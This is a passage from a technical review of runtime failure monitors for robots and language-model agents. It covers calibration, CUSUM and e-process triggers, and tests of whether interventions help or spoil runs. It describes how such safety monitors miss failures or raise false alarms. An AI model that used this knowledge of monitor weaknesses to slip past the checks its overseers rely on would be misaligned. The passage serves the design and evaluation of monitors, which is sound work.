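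With seven episodes, the rank rule sets the threshold at the highest score, and the expected false-alarm rate is one in eight (12.5%), close to the observed rate. The observed rate had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across splits, about what theory predicts for such small sets. There were also only nine failures, so even a monitor that caught all nine could have a miss rate of up to 30%, by the Wilson interval. Because the test used the highest score in the whole episode, an alarm after the cable had dropped still counted as a success.

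Three other scores in the same test, including one made of random numbers, did much worse, with false-alarm rates of 33% to 45%. Ward and colleagues suspect that small, unrepresentative calibration sets caused such mismatches, but some other part of the procedure probably contributed. Random splitting makes the calibration and test episodes exchangeable, so with small sets the rates should vary widely around an average below 15%, not two or three times that.

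Römer and colleagues tested a detector called FIPER under less favorable conditions. It raises an alarm only when two scores are high at once. One measures how unfamiliar the camera images are, and the other how much the robot's possible next movements differ when its control model generates them repeatedly. The detector adds up each score over a short window of recent steps. The five tasks included stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. The researchers calibrated on 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones. In most test runs they changed something, such as the size of the blocks or the position of the rope. The results are averages over the tasks and over limits from 1% to 10%:

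| Threshold | What the limit covers | False alarms | Failures caught | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Whole run | 13% | 59% | 45% of maximum run length |
| Conformal band | Whole run | 16% | 72% | 47% |
| Separate for each step | Single step | 35% | 91% | 30% |

The average limit was 5.5%, so the constant threshold and the band both produced more than twice as many false alarms as allowed. Römer and colleagues attribute this to the changed conditions, since the guarantee covers only runs like those in the calibration set. They also trained the unfamiliarity score on the same successful runs they used for calibration. A network tends to give its own training images unusually low scores, which makes the threshold too low. The small number of real runs is another problem, because under the rank rule 10 runs can support a limit of 10% but none of the stricter limits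 in the test.

The band caught more failures than the constant threshold, but it did not catch them earlier on average. That average includes only the failures each threshold caught, so the band may have caught some of the additional failures late. The separate thresholds gave much earlier alarms, largely because they were lower, but they also stopped more than a third of successful runs. Römer and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile for a robot assisting a surgeon, but not for a warehouse robot where a person must check every alarm.

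If an alarm requires both scores to be high, its false-alarm rate can't exceed that of either score alone, so the limit still holds. If either score could trigger the alarm, the two false-alarm rates could add up, and each score would have to be held to half the limit. Römer and colleagues tried this second variant without halving the limit. With constant thresholds, it caught 93% of failures but raised false alarms in 57% of successful runs.

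*SAFE* is a more demanding test of calibration, because its detector has to work on tasks absent from the calibration set. The detector is a small neural network that reads the internal features of the robot's control model and trains on both successful and failed runs. In the real-robot experiment, the researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and kept three tasks for testing. They set a conformal band on successful runs of the familiar tasks. The false-alarm rate on new tasks was close to the limit on two of the five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three. None of the comparison detectors kept to the limit on all benchmarks either.

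Judging by the plots in *SAFE*, the detector often raised the alarm early in a failing run, sometimes before the point where annotators judged that the robot had failed. Nobody intervened in these runs, so the experiment measures only the timing of alarms. One of the simulators ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets failures continue to the time limit, so a score that only counted seconds would perfectly separate successful runs from failed ones. *SAFE* therefore compares runs of the same task at equal length when it measures how well the scores separate the two.

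If conditions will change in foreseeable ways, the operator can include those changes in the calibration set. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) did this for *SAFE*-type detectors by adding runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions. It tested the detectors under changed conditions with two control models in simulation and two on a real robot. Recalibration alone raised the F1 score by 0.004 to 0.04. Training the detector on the altered runs helped more, raising it by 0.01 to 0.18, plausibly because recalibration only moves the threshold.

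In the hardest of the four settings, the original detector had an F1 score of 0.41, and training on altered runs raised it to 0.58. Flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73. That strategy would be useless as a trigger, and its F1 score is high because most runs fail, but the comparison shows that the conformal threshold could do little to compensate for a weak detector score.

Better scores can take longer to compute. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) run two copies of the robot's control model, trained slightly differently, and measure how much they disagree about the next movement. They set thresholds on 10 to 20 successful runs per task. The monitor raised false alarms in 19% of successful runs, versus 42% and 46% for two detectors of unfamiliar images. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the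 percentages of failures and successes it classified correctly, was 72%, which implies that it caught about 63% of failures. On the real robot, the second copy added 89 milliseconds to each decision. Using four copies raised balanced accuracy from 73% to 78% but added 251 milliseconds, which a designer would have to fit into the time budget.

Comparing a limit with a rate in another unit can be misleading, as experiments by Rolland and colleagues show. Their monitor tracks the objects on a table and compares their movements with those in successful demonstrations. The limit applies to the share of harmless episodes with at least one alarm, and such an episode can consist almost entirely of steps without one. At a limit of 5% the monitor flagged between 0.2% and 3% of harmless steps, and at a limit of 99% only 10% to 15%. Rolland and colleagues conclude that the actual rates do not match the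 limits, but they are comparing steps with episodes. For their main results they used limits of 80% to 95%, at which their stronger score flagged 75% to 80% of failure steps and only about 10% of harmless ones. Those limits allow an alarm in 80% to 95% of harmless episodes, so a robot that stopped at every alarm might rarely finish a task.

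## Combining evidence over time without alarming too late

A trigger that alarms on a single high score needs a high threshold to keep false alarms rare, so it misses dangers that raise the score only moderately. Several moderately high scores together can be strong evidence, but waiting for them delays the alarm.

Even a short wait can remove many alarms. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023), a review of hospital monitors, cites an intensive care unit where a 14-second wait halved the false alarms. In a trauma unit, waiting five seconds would have removed 49% of all alarms.

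### Simple rules

The most common rule requires several high scores in a row. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), which applies it to predictions about business processes, recommends choosing the number of scores and the threshold together. A looser rule requires k high scores among the last m. A moving average replaces each score with a weighted average of recent ones, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ smooth their scores similarly. Uber's system waited for confirmation more crudely, by suppressing braking for one second.

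This comparison of the rules assumes that harmless scores follow a bell curve, that danger raises the average score by one or three standard deviations, and that readings are independent. Each threshold below is measured in standard deviations above the harmless average and gives one false alarm per 930 steps on average.

| Rule | Steps to alarm, small shift (1 SD) | Steps to alarm, large shift (3 SD) |
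|---|---|---|
| One score above 3.07 | 52 | 2.1 |
| Two in a row above 1.83 | 29 | 2.4 |
| Two of the last three above 1.98 | 26 | 2.4 |
| Four in a row above 0.87 | 22 | 4.2 |
| Moving average, 20% weight on the newest score | 10 | 2.4 |
| CUSUM (explained below) | 10 | 2.6 |

The delays in the last two rows come from a textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. Its charts also raise alarms for downward shifts, which a trigger doesn't need, so a trigger has about half as many false alarms as the charts.

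The first row follows from a formula that *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, Izadi and Chen, 2011) derives for independent readings. The average number of extra steps is the chance that a dangerous reading stays below the threshold divided by the chance that it exceeds it, here 98.1% / 1.9%, or about 51.

Counting rules ignore how far each score is from the threshold. A score far above it counts no more than one just above it, and with a consecutive rule, one score just below it restarts the count. Averages and sums use the size of every score. A threshold on individual scores detects large shifts slightly faster, so factories often run one alongside a CUSUM. The false alarms of the two rules add up, so both thresholds have to be a little higher to keep the overall false alarm rate the same.

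### The CUSUM

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. Scores follow one distribution, p₀, until an unknown moment and another, p₁, afterwards. The aim is to raise an alarm soon after the change but rarely before it. The standard method is the CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954. After each score x, it updates a running total:

S = max(0, S + ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)))

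The log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of how many times more likely a score is under danger than under harmless behavior. It is positive if the score is more typical of danger and negative if it is more typical of harmless behavior. For example, if harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and danger shifts the mean to 1, the log-likelihood ratio of a score x is x − 0.5. The monitor adds these ratios over time and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, so that a long harmless period can't cancel later evidence of danger.

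The textbook chapter gives a series in which the average rises after the seventh reading. With a threshold of 5, the CUSUM works like this:

| Step | Score x | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | −0.95 | 0.68 |
| 6 | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 8 (after the shift) | 1.95 | 1.60 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.99 |
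| 12 | 1.43 | 5.92, alarm |

The alarm comes on the fifth reading after the shift. The highest single score, 2.14, came before the shift, so any threshold on single scores that was low enough to detect the shift here would have raised a false alarm first.

If danger is especially likely at the start, for example when a system restarts after an intervention, S can begin at half the threshold instead of zero. In the textbook's calculations, this cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 to 6.4 steps. The average time between false alarms, counting those in both directions, falls only from 465 to 430 steps.

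### How fast any detector can be

The mean time between false alarms, γ, is the average number of harmless steps before the trigger raises an alarm. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes how Lorden in 1971 studied the shortest delay that any method can achieve for a given γ. Lorden measured delay by its average in the worst case, and found that for large γ

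shortest delay ≈ ln γ / D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the dangerous scores from the harmless ones. It is the average log-likelihood ratio of a dangerous score, so it measures how much evidence a dangerous score provides on average, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical. According to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), the CUSUM achieves exactly the shortest possible delay.

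According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), a CUSUM with threshold h runs for at least eʰ harmless steps on average before a false alarm, so a threshold of ln γ is high enough to keep that average at or above γ. Once danger begins, the total climbs toward the threshold by about D per step, which explains the formula.

For a one-standard-deviation shift, the log-likelihood ratio is x − 0.5 and dangerous scores average 1, so D is 0.5. The delay is then about 9.2/0.5 = 18 steps at one false alarm per 10,000 steps, and about 13.8/0.5 = 28 steps at one per million. This formula leaves out a constant, and a closer approximation gives 15 and 24. Either way, making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only nine or ten steps of delay.

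Improving the score shortens the delay far more than tolerating extra false alarms does. D is half the square of the shift, so doubling the shift from one standard deviation to two cuts the delay to about a quarter, or 5 and 7 steps by the formula. Designers can use the formula to check whether a score fits the time budget before they tune anything. At ten frames a second, even 15 steps take 1.5 seconds, nearly twice the braking car's time budget.

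Many operators limit the chance of a false alarm per episode instead of the mean time between false alarms. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a lower bound on detection delay under this limit. The bound grows logarithmically with the episode's length and with the inverse of the permitted false-alarm probability, so doubling the length raises it about as much as halving the probability.

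### When a learned score replaces the likelihood ratio

Designers of triggers rarely know p₀ and p₁, but they can get the log of the ratio for a single reading from a calibrated classifier by subtracting the log-odds of danger in the calibration data from the log-odds of the classifier's score. But if the classifier already reads the whole history, as a language model judging a transcript does, each score includes the earlier evidence, and adding successive scores counts that evidence repeatedly.

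If an uncalibrated score averages above zero on harmless readings, the total keeps rising and eventually triggers a false alarm. The usual remedy is to subtract a constant from each score, set halfway between the harmless and dangerous averages. The total then falls during harmless periods, but the threshold of ln γ no longer guarantees anything.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured how much delay a learned score adds. The task was to detect the first token of a false or unsupported passage in a language model's answer, using 33 measurements per token. The measurements had an estimated divergence of 3.5, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens, Lorden's formula gives a delay of 1.3 tokens. The fastest detector, a recurrent neural network feeding a CUSUM, took 11.5 tokens on average and caught only 24% of the passages. When Itkin counted each miss as the longest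 possible delay, the detectors' average delays rose to 56–66 tokens.

The learned score provided the equivalent of only 0.78 units of evidence per token instead of 3.5. Temperature scaling cannot improve this, because it only rescales the scores. Isotonic regression, which changes the score's shape, raised the figure only to 0.87.

Most of the improvement over a simple detector came from better scores. With a single threshold on each token's score, a linear classifier took 30.8 tokens to raise an alarm and a nonlinear one took 17.9. Adding a CUSUM to the nonlinear classifier reduced the delay to 13.4 tokens, and the recurrent network's further gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

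Correlated scores can cause false alarms. Suppose a harmless shadow raises a camera's danger score to two standard deviations above average and keeps it there for four frames. Each frame adds 1.5 to the CUSUM, which reaches 6 and passes the threshold of 5. If the frames were independent, four scores this high would occur in about one of every 3.7 million sets of four frames. But all four frames show the same shadow, so the later ones add almost no evidence.

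The standard correction for correlation can also be badly wrong. In Itkin's test, successive scores had a correlation of 0.94. The predicted delay was 5.9 tokens without the correction and 126 with it, while the actual delay was 11.5. The correction assumes that the detector takes much longer to fire than scores stay correlated, but it usually fired within that time. It is safer to run the CUSUM on complete harmless episodes, record the highest total in each, and set the threshold with the conformal rank rule.

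### E-processes

An e-process limits the chance of a false alarm in an episode, however often the trigger checks. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the system is behaving harmlessly. Each step multiplies the wealth by a factor that is never negative and, if the hypothesis is true, averages at most 1 given everything seen so far. One such factor is the likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x), where p₁(x) and p₀(x) are the probabilities of the new observation x under harmful and harmless behavior. The trigger raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the limit on the chance of a false alarm. For a limit of 5%, the alarm is raised at $20.

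Under the harmless hypothesis, the chance that the running product ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). A gambler who starts with $1 and quits on reaching $20 ends with at most $1 on average, because no stopping strategy can beat a fair or unfavorable game. If more than 5% of harmless episodes reached $20, the average would exceed 0.05 × $20 = $1, so at most 5% can. The scores may be correlated, as long as each factor takes the earlier scores into account.

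The main weakness of this test is that it is slow to detect danger that begins late. If danger shifts the scores by one standard deviation from the first step, the wealth reaches $20 in about seven steps. But if 100 harmless steps come first, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 50, and reaching $20 then takes more than 100 dangerous steps. A CUSUM avoids this by never letting its sum fall below zero, but it will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough.

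### Monitoring a learned safety certificate

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, from October 2026, applies an e-process to robots. A barrier certificate is a function that assigns a danger level to each state of a system. The level is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a run that starts at level 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ever becoming unsafe. But when a neural network learns the function from data, the last condition may be false, or may become false when circumstances change.

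The monitor bets that the danger level will rise. At each step it multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ × (change in danger level), choosing the stake λ from earlier changes only. It sets λ to zero when the level has recently been falling, so that its wealth isn't depleted before a late fault. In one simulated system, a disturbance began at step 100. For 82% of the starting states, this monitor raised alarms in more than 5% of runs, compared with 18% of the starting states for a monitor that always bet.

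The main robot experiment used a simulated arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and a wine bottle on a rack. In 180 runs, the researchers introduced faults, such as rotating the motion commands or pushing the hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. An alarm triggered a protective stop.

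The researchers tried three alarm boundaries. A constant boundary requires the same wealth throughout the run. An "impatient" boundary is lower early on, which allows faster alarms but weakens the guarantee. A "patient" boundary is higher early on.

| Boundary | Guaranteed limit on false alarms per run | Unsafe faulty runs | Faulty runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 of 180 | 12 |
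| Impatient | 27% | 19 | 10 |
| Constant | 10% | 40 | 10 |
| Patient | 10% | 65 | 12 |

With the impatient boundary, stopping on the alarm prevented 64 of 83 unsafe runs. The monitor raised no alarms in 30 fault-free runs at any setting, and 26 of these runs completed their task with or without the monitor. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of about 10% could still raise no alarms in 30 runs.

The remaining failures were often too fast for the monitor. Under some faults, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds), before enough evidence had built up. In one slower run, the alarm came 52 steps (2.6 seconds) before the arm would have left.

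The guarantee covers only alarms raised while the certificate is valid, so it does not limit alarms in runs that stay safe after the certificate stops being valid. In the simulated system with the disturbance, 47% of runs raised an alarm although none became unsafe. When the researchers pushed the robot's hand with the weaker of two forces, no run became unsafe, but the monitor stopped 15 of 30 runs and two fewer completed their task. An operator who wants to limit unnecessary stops therefore has to measure them separately.

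### Sequential tests for language-model agents

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test to agents that answer questions and solve math problems. A verifier model rates the agent's progress after each step, and a simple classifier estimates how many times more likely the ratings so far are in a failing run than in a successful one. Because this ratio is an estimate, the 1/α threshold no longer guarantees the limit, and a variant of that threshold exceeded the limit on two of three datasets. E-valuator therefore sets its threshold from the highest ratio in each successful calibration run.

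On one question-answering dataset with a false-alarm limit of 40%, E-valuator detected 78% of failing runs, while a similarly calibrated threshold on the verifier's raw ratings detected 36%. Part of this difference arises because E-valuator came closer to the limit, with a false-alarm rate of 31% compared with 12% for the threshold. On one set of math problems, stopping runs early saved 16% of the tokens but reduced the share of correct answers from 57% to 49%.

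*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from such tests. It compared E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on math solutions and harmful conversations. The threshold was competitive in how many failures it caught and raised alarms earlier, while Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite on timing. Schirmer and colleagues averaged each monitor's delay over only the failures it caught. E-valuator caught more failures on the math problems, so some of its extra delay may come from harder cases. Still, a single threshold is simpler and needs less calibration data, so it is a sensible first choice.

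The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of test. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors caught over 90% of wrong solutions when the score came from a verifier trained to check math steps, and about half when it came from the model's own token probabilities.

In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) train the score and the test together. Their monitor learns readable rules from past runs of a coding agent. A rule might flag steps where the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails. The monitor bets on how often such steps occur, and stops the run when its wealth reaches the threshold. On a benchmark of software bugs, the monitor saved 34% of the tokens but stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded.

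The success rate among runs the monitor did not stop rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. These figures imply that the monitor stopped about 30% of failing runs and that about 91% of its alarms were correct. Stopping runs at random would have been correct 82% of the time, because most runs failed.

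## Testing the classifier together with its intervention

An accurate, early alarm can still make a system worse, because the intervention may not help in dangerous cases and may do damage in harmless ones. Testers therefore have to run the system with and without the trigger and compare the results.

Guerin and colleagues made such a comparison for their simulated car with a pedestrian detector. The safety gain (hazard removed), residual hazard (hazard left) and availability cost (useful work lost) of the same monitor depended heavily on what they counted:

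| What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The bottom row is based on only about eight collisions, of which the monitor prevented four. The true share prevented could therefore be anywhere from 22% to 78%, but the loss of driving time is certain. The landing drone shows a similar gap. Its monitor removed 80% of the hazard when each possible landing site was scored separately, but only about a third when the score was based on where the drone landed.

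### Disruption and recovery

Vasudev and colleagues tested interventions on software agents. A critic, a small language model that reads an agent's steps, predicted whether the agent would fail. On tasks it had not seen in training, its area under the ROC curve was 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could do this up to three times per task. The researchers tried both interventions with and without temperature scaling of the critic's scores. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the results were:

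| Agent's language model | Success without the critic | Success with the best of the four variants |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |

Whenever the critic turned a success into a failure, the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. One question asked which *Roseanne* actor appears in *Scream 2*. The agent answered correctly at once without the critic, but with it, an alarm led the agent to search, the search set off another alarm, and the agent ran out of steps before answering. With the critic, MiniMax's share of unanswered questions rose from 3% to 46%.

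Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and the disruption rate d is the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

Intervening helps if p × r > (1 − p) × d. Adding p × d to both sides gives p × (r + d) > d, or

p > d / (r + d).

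Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates in a small pilot. Their pilot used 50 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based benchmark, and the Qwen agent failed 89% of the time. With r = 12% and d = 56%, the threshold is 0.56/0.68 = 82%. The agent failed more often than that, so the rule predicts a gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

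The prediction was correct, but the pilot was too small to support it firmly. The pilot's percentages are consistent with 150 runs (three per task), of which 16 succeeded without the critic and nine of those 16 failed with it. If so, the true disruption rate could be from 33% to 77%, which would put the threshold between 73% and 87%. Uncertainty about r widens the threshold's range further.

On the pilot tasks themselves, the rule adds nothing, because anyone who has measured p, r and d has also measured the change in success. It becomes useful when the failure rate changes, for example because users bring easier tasks, provided that r and d stay about the same. It also treats one rescued task as worth one spoiled task. If preventing a failure is worth H and spoiling a success costs L, the condition becomes

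p × r × H > (1 − p) × d × L.

With H 100 times L, the pilot's rates would justify intervening at any failure rate above 4.5%.

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how the agent reacts to being interrupted. Their strongest evidence is a calculation that a perfect critic, which intervenes only on tasks the agent would otherwise fail, would raise success on the document questions by 4 to 8 percentage points. Running each task twice and always picking the better attempt would raise it by 7 to 11 points.

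But the same calculation shows that false alarms caused most of the loss. For MiniMax, a perfect critic would gain 4 points, whereas the real one lost about 26. The real critic intervened 2.7 times per task on average, close to the maximum of three, so it must have interrupted many runs that were going well. Its area of 0.94 measures how well it ranks cases, so the threshold could still be poor. For Qwen, though, none of the six thresholds tested did better than not intervening.

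Even a correct alarm may not require an intervention. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that operate websites and desktop programs. The agents fixed 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. They fixed 55% of the errors in desktop tasks and 33% in web tasks. A trigger that responds to every real error would therefore interrupt many agents that were about to correct themselves. Duan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which errors an agent will fix, but they did not test what happens when a system acts on those predictions.

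### Replaying the moment of the alarm

Comparing whole runs shows whether the trigger helps overall, but not what a different response to the same alarm would have achieved. *RESCUE* measures this directly for simulated robots. The researchers recorded 1,562 runs of robot arms controlled by two vision-language-action models, saving the complete state of the simulator and the control model every eight or ten steps. They then restored saved states and continued from them 128,340 times. In some of these branches the robot carried on with small random changes to its movements. In others it first followed a fixed script, freezing, putting down anything it was holding and pulling its arm back.

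The recoverability horizon is the last saved state from which an available response still has at least a 50% chance of success, by a cautious estimate. In one of the two main test conditions, 66 runs failed. Of these, 14 contained such a state when the robot could only carry on, and 34 did when it could also use the script. The median horizon moved from step 44 to step 64 of 220. But for a deliberately weakened version of the same control model, adding the script lowered the number of recoverable failures from 50 of 51 to 43.

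The time budget therefore depends on both the danger and the response, so a designer who changes the response has to measure the budget again. Designers also need to compare the timing of alarms with chance. The horizon often came so early that randomly timed alarms came after it in about 73% of recoverable failures.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

A recoverable run may still not be worth interrupting. *RESCUE* analyses this trade-off for the simplest response, which is to stop the robot, reset the scene and start again. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so a correct alarm saves only the rest of the run. A false alarm adds a reset and a new attempt. The paper measures all losses in resets and values a typical successful run of 97 steps at 0.1 resets, so one step is worth 0.1/97 = 0.00103 resets.

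One of their monitors raises an alarm when the robot's hand has hardly moved for some time. In 1,000 attempts under the main condition above, its costs and benefits are as follows:

- About 137 attempts fail. The monitor flags 87.9% of them, or about 121, on average at step 133 of 220. Each alarm saves 87 steps, worth 0.090 resets, so together they save 10.8 resets.
- The other 863 attempts would succeed. Each false alarm costs one reset plus 0.297 for completing the task from a fresh start, minus 0.056 for the 54 steps that the stopped run no longer takes. That makes 1.24 resets.

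The monitor breaks even at 10.8/1.24 = 8.7 false alarms, which is 1.01% of the 863 successful attempts. In general,

break-even false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (share of failures flagged × cost of the steps saved) / cost of a false alarm.

The monitor had a false-alarm rate of 7.25%. Per 1,000 attempts, this gave about 63 false alarms, which lost 78 resets and led to a net loss of 67. The researchers had set the threshold to give a 5% rate on validation data, but that rate would also have been far too high. Even a perfect detector that flagged every failure at the first step would produce a net loss if its false-alarm rate exceeded about 3%.

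Common measures of detection would not have revealed the problem. Across 15 combinations of monitor and test condition, five measures of accuracy and timing favored the monitor in 61 of 75 results. Judged by cost, none of the 15 was demonstrably better than never intervening. The 75 results overlap too much to count as independent tests.

Some of the good scores came from differences in run length, as in one of the *SAFE* simulators. All 262 failures in *RESCUE* ran until the 220-step limit, so a detector that only counted steps had an area under the ROC curve of 1.000. When *RESCUE* evaluated only the early part of each run, the area for the hand-movement monitor fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

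Hospitals have had a related problem. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.87 over all predictions, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 for those made before staff had ordered a first test or treatment. Chance is 0.5, so the model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

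All the runs in *RESCUE* were simulated, all the failures were timeouts, and the researchers assumed how much each outcome was worth. The hand-movement monitor still produced a net loss when they valued a successful run at anything from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, so the exact value placed on time matters little. The omission of damage matters more, because a failure in this model only wastes time. If each flagged failure would also have done damage worth about 0.6 resets, and the stop had prevented it, the monitor would have broken even at its actual false-alarm rate. The result is therefore a warning about monitors that save time, and much weaker evidence about monitors on robots that might injure someone.

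### Predicting the value of intervening

Whether to intervene depends on how much the intervention would help, but most triggers estimate how likely the system is to fail if it continues. Two cases with the same risk can differ completely in how much an intervention would help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied agents on ALFWorld that could continue, hand the task to an expert or quit. They replayed each run to a chosen point and tried all three options. Among cases with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%, because by then even the expert would have failed. Both kinds of case occurred across the range of risk scores, so no threshold could separate them.

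Recalibration does not help, since it rescales the scores without changing their order. Zhang and colleagues used Platt scaling to cut the calibration error of an agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006. The regret of the decisions, which is the average gap in value between the best action and the one chosen, stayed at 0.318.

What did help was changing the label that the classifier learns. Zhang and colleagues kept the 26 input features, the type of classifier and the search for thresholds the same:

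| What the classifier learns to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 |
| The value of continuing | 0.451 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 |
| The value of handing over to the expert | 0.094 |

This experiment used an idealized expert. A live test on 300 new tasks used GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the agents' own, as the expert. A trigger based on failure risk handed over 48% of tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate.

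The size of the benefit depends on the intervention. Regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169 on a benchmark of simulated science experiments, but only from 0.423 to 0.394 on math problems, where the intervention was to have the same model check its own answer. On document questions, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. In the live test, the better controller improved on the ordinary trigger in all six groups of runs. However, on a scale where success counts as 1 and failure as −1, its average score was only 0.03 above what the agent would have earned by quitting every task immediately.

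Collecting the labels roughly doubles the computation needed for the training runs, because each run has to branch and continue in more than one way. In a separate test with four possible actions, using a quarter of the extra branches gave 92% of the benefit. The harder requirement to meet is that engineers must be able to rewind the environment, which rules out most live systems.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, applied the same idea to a milder intervention, having an ALFWorld agent look at its surroundings again. When the agent's last observation was two steps out of date, looking again rescued 17 of 106 tasks and spoiled 10. When the observation was correct, it rescued two and spoiled six. They then trained a rule on such paired results to predict when looking again would help. In 300 test runs, the rule rescued 11 and spoiled two, raising success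 from 70.3% to 73.3%. A plain error detector that intervened about as often rescued six and spoiled none. The difference between the rule and the detector is within the noise, so these results support predicting an intervention's value less strongly than Zhang and colleagues' results do.

### Where interventions helped

Interventions tend to be worthwhile when failures are common or when a false alarm does little damage. In *RESCUE*, the largest demonstrated saving came from a weakened robot that failed in 34% of its runs. Replacing the reset with the recovery script also cut the monitors' net losses by a factor of 3 to 13, but did not produce demonstrable gains in the main conditions.

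The clearest evidence that the response matters comes from Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*. Their monitor stops coding agents that seem likely to fail at fixing a software bug. They compared two ways of restarting after the same alarms. One starts from scratch. The other also starts with a fresh conversation but offers the agent the code changes from the stopped run, which it can inspect, use or ignore. For the agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, the reported percentages correspond to 194 alarms in 500 runs:

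| | Restart from scratch | Restart with earlier changes on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs rescued, of 114 | 23 | 33 |
| Successful runs lost, of 80 | 22 | 7 |
| Success rate (66.6% without the trigger) | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens used | 18% | 44% |

With a precision of only 59%, this trigger would look mediocre in a detection benchmark. It works because a restart does so little harm that 73 of the 80 wrongly stopped runs still succeed. However, the gain takes a good deal of computing, and a buyer would need to compare it with what the same tokens could achieve elsewhere.

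Wang and colleagues also tested an intervention that leaves the agent running and sends it advice from a stronger model. The advice raised a weaker agent's success rate by 4.2 points but lowered the Qwen3.6-27B agent's by 3.2. An intervention that passed testing on one model may therefore need retesting when the operator upgrades to another.

In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) separated the benefit of replanning at the right time from the benefit of extra planning. While a robot carries out a planned sequence of movements, the system predicts what the cameras should see if the movements work, and replans when the actual images differ too much from the prediction. In simulated kitchens, the success rate was 27.6% with replanning at regular intervals and 31.5% with replanning when the trigger fired. Both methods made practically the same number of calls to the control model, so the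 timing accounted for about four percentage points. Better repairs and a memory of completed steps raised the rate to 36.1%.

Liu and colleagues also worked in simulation, returning runs to the moment of the alarm and trying different repairs. Rewriting every movement that could still change rescued 13.2% of runs and spoiled 6.8%. A repair that kept more of the old plan when the alarm was weak rescued 16.9% and spoiled 2.8%. These runs contained artificial disturbances, such as a slipping object. In runs without disturbances, the full system raised the success rate from 61.4% to 68.9%.

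### A test procedure

1. **Fix the response and the score.** Write down exactly what the alarm sets off, and count harm, lost work and human time on one scale. A different response needs a new test.

2. **Run a paired pilot.** Run the same 50 to 100 tasks with and without the trigger, and count rescues and disruptions separately. If the system can be rewound, start both runs from the moment of the alarm. The standard error of the change in success is roughly √(rescues + disruptions) divided by the number of pairs. Vasudev and colleagues' pilot, with about 16 rescues and nine disruptions in 150 pairs, gives a gain of 4.7 points, plus or minus 6.5. A loss like MiniMax's would be obvious after 50 pairs, at about 26 points plus or minus 16. A small pilot can therefore expose a disaster, but it usually can't confirm a modest gain.

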